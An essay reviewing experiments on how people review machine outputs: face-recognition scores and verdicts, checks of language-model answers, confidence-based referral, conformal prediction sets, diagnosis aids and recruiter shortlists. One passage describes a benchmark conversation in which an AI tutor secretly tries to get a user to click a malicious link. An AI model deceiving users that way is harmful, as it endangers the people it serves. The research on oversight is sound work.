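Fingerprints may be easier to compare than faces in one respect, because ridge patterns persist while a face can change a great deal in ten years. But latent prints are often small and distorted. Face examiners also avoided highly confident false matches in the small European proficiency test, where they had hours to work and could answer "inconclusive". This suggests that time and caution matter more than the type of image.

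Examiners might be more careful when they know they are being tested. Gardner and colleagues raise this concern about ordinary proficiency tests, but their hidden tests in Houston also produced no false identifications. But Houston may not be typical. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* notes that the Houston programme would be hard to copy in smaller laboratories without a separate quality division, and a laboratory that secretly tests its own staff may be unusually careful in other ways.

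Working conditions could also make examiners less cautious. Aggadi and colleagues gave 56 examiners borderline comparisons and found that those who reported more stress made more identifications. The 14 ordinary comparisons all involved matching prints, so the extra identifications there were correct. The same willingness to decide would probably produce more false identifications when the print is a close non-match.

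## Experiments on showing reviewers the machine's scores and verdicts

Researchers can't easily control reviewers' stress, training or caution, which vary between offices, but they can change what a reviewer sees on the screen more easily. Several teams have shown people the same faces while changing the score or verdict that supposedly came from a machine. If the researchers assign these labels at random, the labels carry no information about the faces, so any difference in people's judgements must come from the labels.

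### Random scores on three innocent men

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which 149 participants, recruited online, saw a surveillance image of a criminal suspect and three candidates that a face recognition program had supposedly found. The researchers had actually found the candidates through Google image searches, and all three were presumably innocent. The candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned without regard to their faces.

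The scores had no detectable effect on whom participants chose. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% picked the candidate with a score of 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84. But participants gave higher similarity ratings to the faces with higher scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.21 for the candidate with a score of 98, 3.58 for the one with 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84.

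The ratings followed the scores but the choices didn't, which is odd because people presumably choose the face they find most similar. The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on choices. With 110 choices, the true share for the top-scored candidate could have been as high as about 43%. The faces appeared in random order, but the first one shown seems always to have had the score of 98, so its position could account for some of the difference in ratings.

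About 74% of the participants chose an innocent man. Seeing three scores above 80 might have made them think the culprit must be on the list, but every participant saw scores in this task, so it is unknown how many would have chosen someone without scores.

In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with random personal histories. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, another was already in prison when the crime took place, and the third had served in the US Coast Guard. This time the labels did affect choices. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% picked the man with the convictions, 26.2% the man in prison and 22.6% the man from the Coast Guard.

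Twenty-two participants accused a man who couldn't have committed the crime. The researchers suspect that some of them noticed he had been in prison but not when. Participants were generally inattentive. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true.

The experiment can't show that a criminal record sways people more than a number does, because the two tasks also differed in the race of the faces. The criminal history task used only faces of Black men and the score task only faces of white men, while 69% of the participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to match, and they are more open to influence when a judgement is hard. The difference between the two tasks could therefore come from race, from the type of information or from both. Many police systems show a score and personal details together, so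 both may influence a reviewer.

### How a verdict moves the threshold for a match

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed volunteers verdicts instead of scores in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces, and analysed the answers of the 343 who had also judged some celebrity faces correctly. Some volunteers saw no labels. The rest saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, supposedly the decision of a computer or of another human. Each pair had the right label for half of these volunteers and the wrong one for the other half.

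| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

Like the design of a lineup, a label could change people's discrimination, which is how well they tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs, or their threshold, which is how similar two faces must seem before they call them a match. If the labels had distracted volunteers from the faces, discrimination would have dropped, and no choice of threshold could have made up for it. If a "same" label only lowers the threshold, people discriminate as well as before but accept more matches, both true and false.

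The results fit a change in the volunteers' threshold. Howard and colleagues measured the threshold on a scale where zero means no preference for either answer and higher numbers mean the volunteer demands more similarity. The threshold was 0.05 with a "same" label and 0.27 with a "different" label. Discrimination, measured as d′, was 1.24 with a "same" label, 1.38 with a "different" label and 1.39 with no label. The margins of error for these three numbers overlap, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the labels reduced discrimination, though a small loss is possible.

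It made no difference whether the label came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). People's stated trust in a source may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

The same change of threshold can help or harm, depending on how accurate the machine is. Half of the labels in this experiment were wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. If the labels had been right 95% of the time and had moved people's answers by the same amounts, reviewers would have accepted about 71.7% of true matches and 17.4% of false ones, and their accuracy would have risen from 75.5% to about 77%. But they would have accepted 25% of the pairs that the machine wrongly called matches, compared with 19% if they had worked alone.

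These numbers also give a rough measure of laundering. Of every 25 false matches that reviewers approved after seeing the machine's "same" label, they would have approved about 19 without it and the other six because of it. The label would also make their approval weaker evidence. When a reviewer who saw no label calls a match, the odds that the pair shows the same person are multiplied by about 3.7 (70/19). If the reviewer had already seen the label, the odds are multiplied by only about 2.9 (72/25), and a detective who doesn't know about the label will overestimate the strength of the match.

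### What people do with an accurate machine

Labels that are wrong half the time are much less accurate than modern software. Carragher and Hancock (2022) simulated much better systems in five experiments with participants in the UK. Each participant judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with the system's verdicts shown. Participants were told to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. The software behind the simulation had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its answers to create errors. In the first four experiments, they reversed the answers for the pairs closest to the software's threshold for a match, where real errors would be most likely.

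| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system | Right verdicts overruled, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 14.5% |
| Verdict and score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 11.3% |
| Accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 9.5% |
| Accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 12.6% |
| Wrong on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 8.4% |
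| Wrong on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 8.2% |

The system's help raised people's accuracy by 7 to 10 points, but they were always 7 to 14 points less accurate than the system alone.

The last column comes from the net-effect formula, which subtracts the right answers that review spoils from the errors it fixes. In the first row, review lowered accuracy by 14.1 points. Participants must therefore have overruled between 14.5% of the system's right verdicts, if they fixed none of its errors, and 16.9%, if they fixed all of them. The system made only two errors in 84 pairs, so fixing both would have raised accuracy by just 2.4 points, and overruling more than about 2.4% of the right verdicts would have wiped out that gain. Participants overruled at least 12 of the 82 right verdicts, although the researchers had told them exactly how accurate the system was.

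Participants also failed to correct many of the machine's errors. On the few pairs with a wrong verdict in the first experiment, accuracy was 10 points lower for same-person pairs and 12 points lower for different-person pairs than among people who had no help. This automation bias reduced overall accuracy much less than the opposite fault, ignoring good advice. But the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Participants leaned towards answering "different" when they judged alone, so many of the right verdicts they overruled were probably true matches. In a police search, those mistakes would lose leads rather than accuse innocent people.

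Two of the experiments also included a system that was right only 54.8% of the time. People who saw its verdicts got 73.6% of pairs right in one experiment and 75.0% in the other, about the same as they had managed alone. Their accuracy held up even when the researchers told them only that the system would be right on "most" pairs, so they must have worked out that it wasn't much use. Human review improved on the machine's accuracy by about 20 points, but the participants could have done just as well without the machine.

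Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed these experiments to see how efficiently people had combined the system's advice with their own judgement. They compared people's performance with statistical models ranging from efficient to very inefficient, and found that it was closest to the least efficient ones.

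A calculation gives some idea of how much was lost. In the first experiment, d′ was 3.96 for the system and 1.67 for people alone. If their errors were unrelated and each partner's evidence got the right weight, the two together could have reached:

d′ = √(3.96² + 1.67²) ≈ 4.30

People with the system's help reached only 2.34. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they saw the system's verdict but not the evidence behind it, and people and software tend to struggle with the same faces. But they could have reached 3.96 by accepting every verdict.

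Reviewers' ratings can also be averaged with the software's, so that reviewers don't have to combine the two themselves. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) tried this with a version of the same face test in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, using ratings from people who hadn't seen the software's. The average was usually more accurate than the software alone if the person wasn't much less accurate than the software.

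### Which of the machine's errors people notice

A common argument for human review is that software sometimes makes mistakes that any person would spot. Carragher and Hancock tested this in their last experiment with two systems that were equally accurate but made different errors. One was wrong on pairs that people judging alone got right about 96% of the time, and the other on pairs they got right only about 45% of the time. The researchers expected people to fix the first system's easy errors and so outperform that system alone.

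Accuracy was almost the same with both systems, at 82.9% and 83.1%. People did worse when the system gave the wrong answer, and the drop was larger on hard pairs than on easy ones.

Participants must still have fixed more of the easy errors than the hard ones. They probably did no better overall because they also overruled more correct verdicts. A system that was wrong only on easy pairs was right on all the hardest ones, where people's own impressions were most likely to mislead them. If participants fixed 85% of the easy errors, for example, the formula implies that they overruled about 17% of the correct verdicts.

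Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, studied genuine errors rather than artificial ones like these. Two open-source programs compared 5,460 pairs of faces, and at least one program was wrong on 363 of them. People recruited online then judged those 363 pairs, along with 180 that both programs had got right. Three people judged each pair without seeing the programs' answers.

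People were less certain about the pairs that a program had got wrong, and their own errors were concentrated on those pairs. Pairs that both programs had got wrong were generally harder still, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance. If a police force runs two programs and both return the same wrong person, a human reviewer is therefore less likely than usual to notice the error.

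When Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues averaged the three people's answers, the average was wrong on fewer than 5% of the different-person pairs, even though more than half of those pairs had been falsely matched by at least one program. It was wrong on about 30% of the same-person pairs. The false-match rate was far better than the passport experiment's, but averaging three answers removes some individual mistakes, and these photographs came from only 600 people, not from a search of more than a million. Some of the programs' false matches were also easy to reject because the two people seemed to differ in gender or ethnicity.

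The programs' scores helped decide which pairs people should review, which can be done without showing reviewers the scores. Together, the two programs were right on 93.5% of pairs. When people reviewed the least certain pairs first, accuracy rose quickly, because the errors they could fix were concentrated among those pairs. It rose even faster when they started with the pairs on which the programs disagreed.

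Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested reviewers on errors that current commercial software makes. They took nearly nine million comparisons by four algorithms and picked out pairs of different people that scored high enough to count as matches. Some would pass only a fairly lenient threshold, which between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people would clear. Others would pass a very strict threshold, which fewer than one in 100,000 would clear. The 801 untrained reviewers judged 12 pairs each without seeing the software's decisions.

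The reviewers caught some of the false matches, but a smaller share of those that had passed stricter thresholds. This supports the earlier prediction that a reviewer's fix rate falls as the machine improves. A strict threshold can still be the better choice, because fewer false matches may remain after review. For example, if a lenient threshold produces 100 false matches and reviewers catch 80, 20 remain, but if a stricter one produces ten and reviewers catch half, five remain.

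Edakoth and colleagues also found that reviewers caught more errors from some algorithms than from others, and suggested that buyers should take this into account. Two equally accurate programs could differ in how easily people can correct them, but the evidence for this is thin so far. The test included only nine false matches from each algorithm, so a few unusually deceptive pairs could have made one algorithm look harder to supervise than another.

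### When impostors are rare

Most of these experiments used a far higher proportion of mismatched pairs than an officer would meet at a border, where nearly everyone travels on their own passport. In an earlier study, people working without a machine missed a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half the mismatches when only 10% of pairs were.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested whether software helps people spot mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. London residents judged 160 pairs of men's faces, 16 of which were mismatched. They rated each pair first without help and then again after seeing the answer from real face recognition software. The software was right every time, and the researchers told participants that it had been more than 99.9% accurate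 on similar tests.

The software's answers made people more accurate, but none of the 110 participants got every pair right, even though they could have done so by copying the software. Half of them answered questions about their trust in AI, and their answers didn't predict how much the software helped them. People who were better at matching faces on their own tended to make better use of the software's advice. Mueller and colleagues cite another experiment in which a few participants did reach perfect accuracy with a machine's help.

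Greater trust isn't obviously the answer, because it should lead people to accept more of a machine's wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. Reviewers who completely trusted a very accurate machine would be very accurate themselves, but they would never correct its errors.

### Number, verdict, rank or nothing

Mueller and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting the software's answer. One group of 54 people saw its similarity score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as a match. Another group of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch".

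Both groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but they differed in their thresholds for answering "match", as Howard's volunteers had. People who saw only the verdict answered "match" more readily, which made them more likely to miss an impostor. Their confidence also rose by about the same amount whether the software had given a near-certain score or one that barely reached its threshold. People who saw the score became much more confident when it was far from 0.5 and changed their minds less when it was close. For these reasons, Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the score.

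The evidence doesn't fully support that recommendation. The software made no errors on these faces, so the experiment couldn't show whether the score helps people catch errors. The two groups also took part in separate studies, one after the other, so people weren't assigned to a display at random. And a third group of 111 people, who knew nothing about any software, leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict-only group did. Perhaps seeing mostly matched pairs makes people inclined to answer "match", and seeing the score reduces this tendency. In that case, the verdict alone did little harm, and the score helped modestly.

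Carragher and Hancock's second experiment was a more direct test of whether a score helps people find errors. They gave the two wrong verdicts scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold of 0.5 than the score of any right verdict. Someone who overruled only those two would have got everything right. But people didn't use the score to pick them out. Accuracy was 86.6% with the score and 83.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants could answer only "same" or "different", so the experiment might have missed changes in confidence like those Mueller and colleagues found.

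Both experiments also made the score easier to understand than it often is in practice. Participants knew that the scale ran from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the dividing line, but a reviewer who sees only a raw score lacks this information.

Much less is known about how rank affects the review of faces. The evidence that position matters comes mainly from fingerprint examiners. In the face experiment with three candidates, the candidate with the top score also seems to have been listed first, and even the combination had no clear effect on choices.

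Hiding scores and ranks keeps them from influencing reviewers, but it doesn't make similar faces easier to tell apart. In the passport experiment, people saw the faces in shuffled order without scores and still chose wrong candidates very often. Howard's volunteers judged 19% of different-person pairs to be the same person when they saw no label, and a "same" label raised that rate by only six percentage points. Hiding the machine's output would also have removed the help that raised accuracy in Carragher and Hancock's experiments.

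All of these comparisons except the one with three candidates used single pairs of faces, so their results may not apply to lists. Most candidates on a list are wrong, whereas most of the pairs in the passport-style test by Mueller and colleagues were matches. A reviewer who sees mostly wrong faces might become stricter instead of more lenient. But every face on a list comes with an implied verdict, because the software has already selected it as a possible match. If this implied verdict worked like a "same" label and raised the risk of accepting each wrong face from 19% to 25%, the chance of accepting at least one of eight wrong faces would rise from about 81% to 90%, assuming the eight judgements were independent.

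Scores also show how the candidates on a list compare, which could help a reviewer find the right person when the software has ranked that person first. The experiment with random scores couldn't test this because the right person was never on the list.

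## Studies of shortlists of answers, diagnoses and job applicants

Shortlists are also common in tasks other than identifying people, and researchers have studied how people use lists of answers, diagnoses and job applicants. Some of these experiments measure how accurate the machine would have been alone, which the passport experiment couldn't do.

### Choosing between a model's top two answers

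Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on questions an AI model was unsure about. The questions covered science, fact-finding, long stories and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence. Its most common answer was right for 68.9% of 952 test questions. People recruited online got 43.5% right on their own, or 49.9% when the researchers took the most common answer from several people.

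The researchers then picked the questions with the lowest model confidence and showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table gives the results for 122 of these questions.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People with the two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
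| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong. The second gain could be due to chance, since the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 13.

With the suggestions, people did about as well as the model because their corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. By the net-effect formula, they fixed 24.6% of its 76 wrong answers (about 19) and spoiled 39.1% of its 46 right ones (about 18), for a net gain of roughly one answer.

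People adopted one of the suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. (Of those who did so when it was wrong, 22% still got the question right, presumably because the other suggestion was sometimes correct.) Adoption was only about 1.26 times as likely when the model was right, so it was weak evidence that the model was right.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. The averages don't quite show that, since people were no less accurate with the suggestions even where the model was wrong. There are clearer signs in individual questions. On 15 questions, neither suggestion was right, and most people working alone found the answer but most people with the suggestions did not. Some of these questions were tedious to work through, and people seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut. On 18 other questions, most people got the answer right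 despite two wrong suggestions.

On 20 questions, most people also gave a wrong answer even though one of the suggestions was correct. In two of the question sets, the correct answer to these questions was often the second suggestion, so people may have settled on the first. That resembles the effect of position on fingerprint examiners, although the second suggestion may also have come with a weaker explanation.

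A different way of dividing the work did worse on some questions. The model split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was sure of and passed the rest to people. This method got all 17 deception questions wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to make the user click a malicious link, but the model split the task into ten questions about gardening, none of which concerned the tutor's behaviour. Reviewers can't catch an error if the machine's selection hides it, just as fingerprint examiners can't identify someone the software left off the list.

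### Checking an answer that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's standard answer was right for exactly three of each person's four.

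Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. They would have got 75% by copying its standard answers.

The model was wrong once for each of the 192 people, and by the researchers' counts 72 of them (37.5%) got that question right. For overall accuracy to be 71%, people must also have got wrong about 18% of the questions the model got right. They therefore fixed the model's errors at about twice the rate at which they spoiled its right answers. Because the model was right 75% of the time, they needed a ratio of three to one to match its accuracy, and they finished four points below it.

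Even the 37.5% overstates how often people caught the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved slips, outside knowledge or people who had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, people noticed that the model had contradicted itself or worked out the answer from its responses. A stronger model would probably contradict itself less often.

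After questioning the model, people agreed with about 82% of its right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones. Their agreement therefore multiplied the odds that the model was right by about 1.3, close to the figure for the imaginary reviewer who approved most of the machine's suggestions. An answer with a 75% chance of being right would have about an 80% chance after a person agreed with it.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they began. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no overall benefit. They did better on the questions the model got wrong. That comparison was unplanned and needs repeating, but it suggests that showing reviewers arguments for every candidate may be safer than showing them arguments for only the top-ranked one.

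More time didn't solve the problem. In the second experiment, 106 paid freelancers each checked 48 answers from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also had a list, written by the model, of things to look up to test its answer. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, so neither group was more accurate than someone who had accepted every answer unread.

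Checked answers were right no more often than unchecked ones, but checking made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This comes close to laundering in a laboratory, because a file that recorded 20 minutes of careful checking would look like strong support for an answer.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who consulted a model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that some participants probably had knowledge the model lacked. Such people can answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest, without judging whether its reasoning is sound. This advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows.

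### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Asking people to review only the cases where the AI has low confidence should keep them from changing too many of its right answers to wrong ones. This worked well for pairs of faces. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried it at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to decide whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were factually accurate, and the researchers had reliable verdicts for 1,918 of them. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

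The checker was right 87.7% of the time. People were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. On the 280 sentences for which the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, though, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest gave 89.3%, which was 1.6 points better than the checker alone. The gain follows a simple rule:

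gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − machine's accuracy on them)

Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. The true gain may be a little smaller, since the researchers chose 62% partly because it worked well on these same sentences.

The rule also limits how much human review can improve the results. If people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, the gain would have been 5.8 points. The checker made about 236 errors, but people saw only about 111 of them. The rest, more than half, were confident errors that nobody reviewed.

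The researchers next showed people varying amounts of the checker's work on the uncertain sentences. People who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were more accurate than unaided people when the checker was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People who saw only the search results and selected quotations from web pages did better. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the checker was right, and it didn't fall where the checker was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). In a follow-up with more people per sentence, majority votes based on this evidence brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, 3.6 percentage points above the checker alone.

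Hiding the verdict also makes a person's agreement more informative. People who saw only the evidence reached the checker's verdict about 79% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so their agreement multiplied the odds that the verdict was right by about 2.2. In the two experiments where people saw the model's answers, agreement multiplied the odds by about 1.3. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed, but the difference is what we would expect if people are less able to copy an answer they can't see.

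By a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer helped, and the fullest display, which included the checker's confidence, made them less accurate overall. Sending uncertain sentences to people still worked, with an accuracy of 90.3%.

Referring a model's low-confidence cases to people works only if people do better than the model on those cases. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the human majority got 35.2% of the low-confidence questions right and the model got 37.7%. Their best rule for dividing all the questions between people and the model gained 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. A better rule could in principle have gained more, because the human majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions. But the model's confidence was a poor guide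 to which questions those were, and no guide at all on the deception questions.

### Lists that grow when the model is unsure

The length of a list can also show how uncertain the machine is. A prediction set has one entry when the case is clear and more when it isn't, whereas a fixed list of three always has three. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the length of each set so that a target share of the sets, such as 90%, contain the right answer.

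Suppose a program labels photographs of household objects and gives each possible label a probability. Its developers test it on 99 photographs whose labels they know. They score each photograph by subtracting the probability of the right label from 1, so a probability of 0.80 gives a score of 0.20, and a higher score means the program did worse. The 90th lowest score is 0.85. For each new photograph, the program then lists every label that would score below 0.85, which means every label with a probability above 0.15. A clear photograph with 0.97 for "kettle" gets a list of one label, while a photograph with 0.50 for "bowl", 0.30 for "plate" and 0.12 for "lid" gets a list of two.

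This works because a new photograph's score is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions relative to the 99 old scores, and 90 of those positions are below the cutoff. The list will therefore include the right label 90% of the time, however good or bad the program is, though a bad program will produce longer lists.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, and blurred probes might not. It is also an average over all lists. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that this average doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy for lists with a single entry, which people are most likely to accept without thinking. Finally, the guarantee assumes that every case has a right label. If a thief has no photograph in the database, there is no right label unless the developers add "not on file" as a possible answer.

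*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with lists of three labels in a randomised trial of 450 people. The trial used three tasks: naming objects photographed from odd angles and shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, and deciding what kind of thing a proper name referred to. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right label about equally often.

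| Task | Model's top label right | List of three contains the right label | Prediction set contains the right label | Average size of prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 labels |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 labels |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 labels |

People were more accurate with prediction sets than with lists of three in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right instead of 55.4%. The benefit was greatest when the set had only one label.

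That last result suggests that people with prediction sets may have done better partly because they could copy the model more often. The researchers didn't tell people which of the three labels the model ranked first, but a set with only one label reveals the model's top choice. People still didn't copy the model as often as they could have, and in the emotion and name tasks its top label was right more often than people were with either kind of list. People with a list did better than the model alone only in the object task, where even unaided people beat the model.

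People often chose the wrong label even when the right one was on the list. In the emotion task, people with prediction sets were wrong 40.9% of the time, but only 8.2% of the sets lacked the right label. At least four in five errors must therefore have happened when the set included the right label.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. A quarter had no help, a quarter saw the model's top label and its score, a quarter saw the top ten labels with scores, and a quarter saw a prediction set. All three kinds of help raised the average from about seven correct answers out of 16 to about ten.

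The best way to show people the model's labels depended on the photographs. Some were ordinary, while others had heavy blur, frost or snow added, which made the model much less reliable. On distorted photographs that were still fairly easy, people got 89.6% right with the top label alone, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with the prediction set. On the hardest distorted photographs, people did best with prediction sets, even though the sets averaged 30 labels or more. On hard ordinary photographs, people with prediction sets got 74.2% right when the set was relatively short and 52.8% when it was long. Photographs that produce long sets are harder anyway, so length may account for only part of that drop.

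Longer lists also seem to have discouraged people from thinking for themselves. When people saw only the top label and it was obviously wrong, they tended to search for a better one. With longer lists, they often picked a wrong label even though the right one was listed. When people mislabeled ordinary photographs, the right label was on their list 60% of the time with prediction sets and 80% of the time with the top ten.

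If people do worse when they have more freedom, a system could make them choose from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large experiment in which people who had to choose from the list were more accurate than people who could also answer "Other" and pick something else. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that when people were free to leave the list, there were consistently fewer cases in which they found a right answer that wasn't on it than cases in which they missed one that was.

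Requiring reviewers to choose from the list works well for labelling objects but very badly for police searches. A photograph of a kettle always has a right label, and a well-made list nearly always includes it, so people who choose a label outside the list usually make the labelling worse. In a police search, the thief may well not be on the candidate list, so the reviewer must be free to reject everyone on it.

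People who may choose freely also lack a clear rule for using a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use one isn't well defined. Someone who knows the probability of each label can pick the most likely one, but a set of four labels alone doesn't show whether one is far more likely than the rest.

### Doctors and lists of possible diagnoses

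The same difficulty arises in medicine, where a doctor may read a prediction set as a colleague's list of diagnoses worth considering. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such sets with the labels several experts had given the same cervical samples. The sets reliably included the right class but often added unlikely ones. A doctor who took every entry seriously could investigate conditions that no expert had suspected.

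Trials of AI help for doctors have had mixed results. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, had clinicians work through cases with either conventional resources or a chatbot designed for collaboration, which could present its view alongside the clinician's and criticise both. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than the conventional group, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders was small and could be due to chance, so the trial showed no visible harm from doctors anchoring on the AI's opinion. But average scores can't show whether doctors accepted the AI's wrong diagnoses more often when they saw them first. Testing that would require a trial that planted wrong diagnoses and counted how many of them doctors accepted in each order.

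*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar about a study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure and 90% on another, yet its help didn't improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar's team concluded that the radiologists had given the AI too little weight, which was also the fault that reduced accuracy most in the face-matching experiments with very accurate systems. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and it made radiologists worse when it was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that AI should read the cases it is confident about, and that doctors should handle the rest and see the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. As with the fact-checking system, nobody would then catch the AI's confident errors.

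In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, doctors did better than a language model. The doctors gave a diagnosis first, and the model then responded. The doctors were right in 162 of 200 cases. The model disagreed with 14 of those diagnoses and with 28 of the 38 wrong ones. Its disagreement was a useful warning, since the doctor was wrong in two-thirds of the cases where they disagreed. The model's help didn't substantially improve the doctors' accuracy, but it did help them recognise and explain uncertainty. When the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the doctor still has to work out which, and the right diagnosis may be one that neither has suggested.

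When the model agreed with an expert, the expert was right 148 times out of 158 (about 94%). The model agreed with 91% of right diagnoses and 26% of wrong ones, so its agreement multiplied the odds that a diagnosis was right by about 3.5. That is stronger evidence than a person's agreement gave in either experiment where people saw the model's answer first. The model's agreement wasn't fully independent, since it used the doctor's diagnosis as a reference, but it was evidently less likely to agree with a wrong answer than those people were.

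### Shortlists of job applicants

Job shortlists are hard to score for accuracy, so studies of hiring tend to measure other outcomes. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) measured gender balance at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, software has first shown recruiters a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they may use or skip. Names, photographs and gender are hidden.

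The study covered 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. It divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men they contacted, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the list by recruiters who used it | 0.79 |
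| Found by the same recruiters in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |
| All those contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the list chose a group from it that was more balanced than the software's top recommendations. The candidates they then found in their own searches were even more balanced, and their final group was more balanced than that of recruiters who had skipped the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the recommendations improved the recruiters' later searches.

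The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy. The vacancies in the two groups may have attracted different people.

These figures also don't show that recruiters corrected the software's mistakes. Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs, and 71% of the people contacted never replied. The comparison is with everyone in the database rather than the people qualified for each vacancy. If most vacancies were in trades with few women, an accurate and unbiased recruiter would have a ratio below 1. A recruiter could move the ratio towards 1 by choosing either better or worse candidates.

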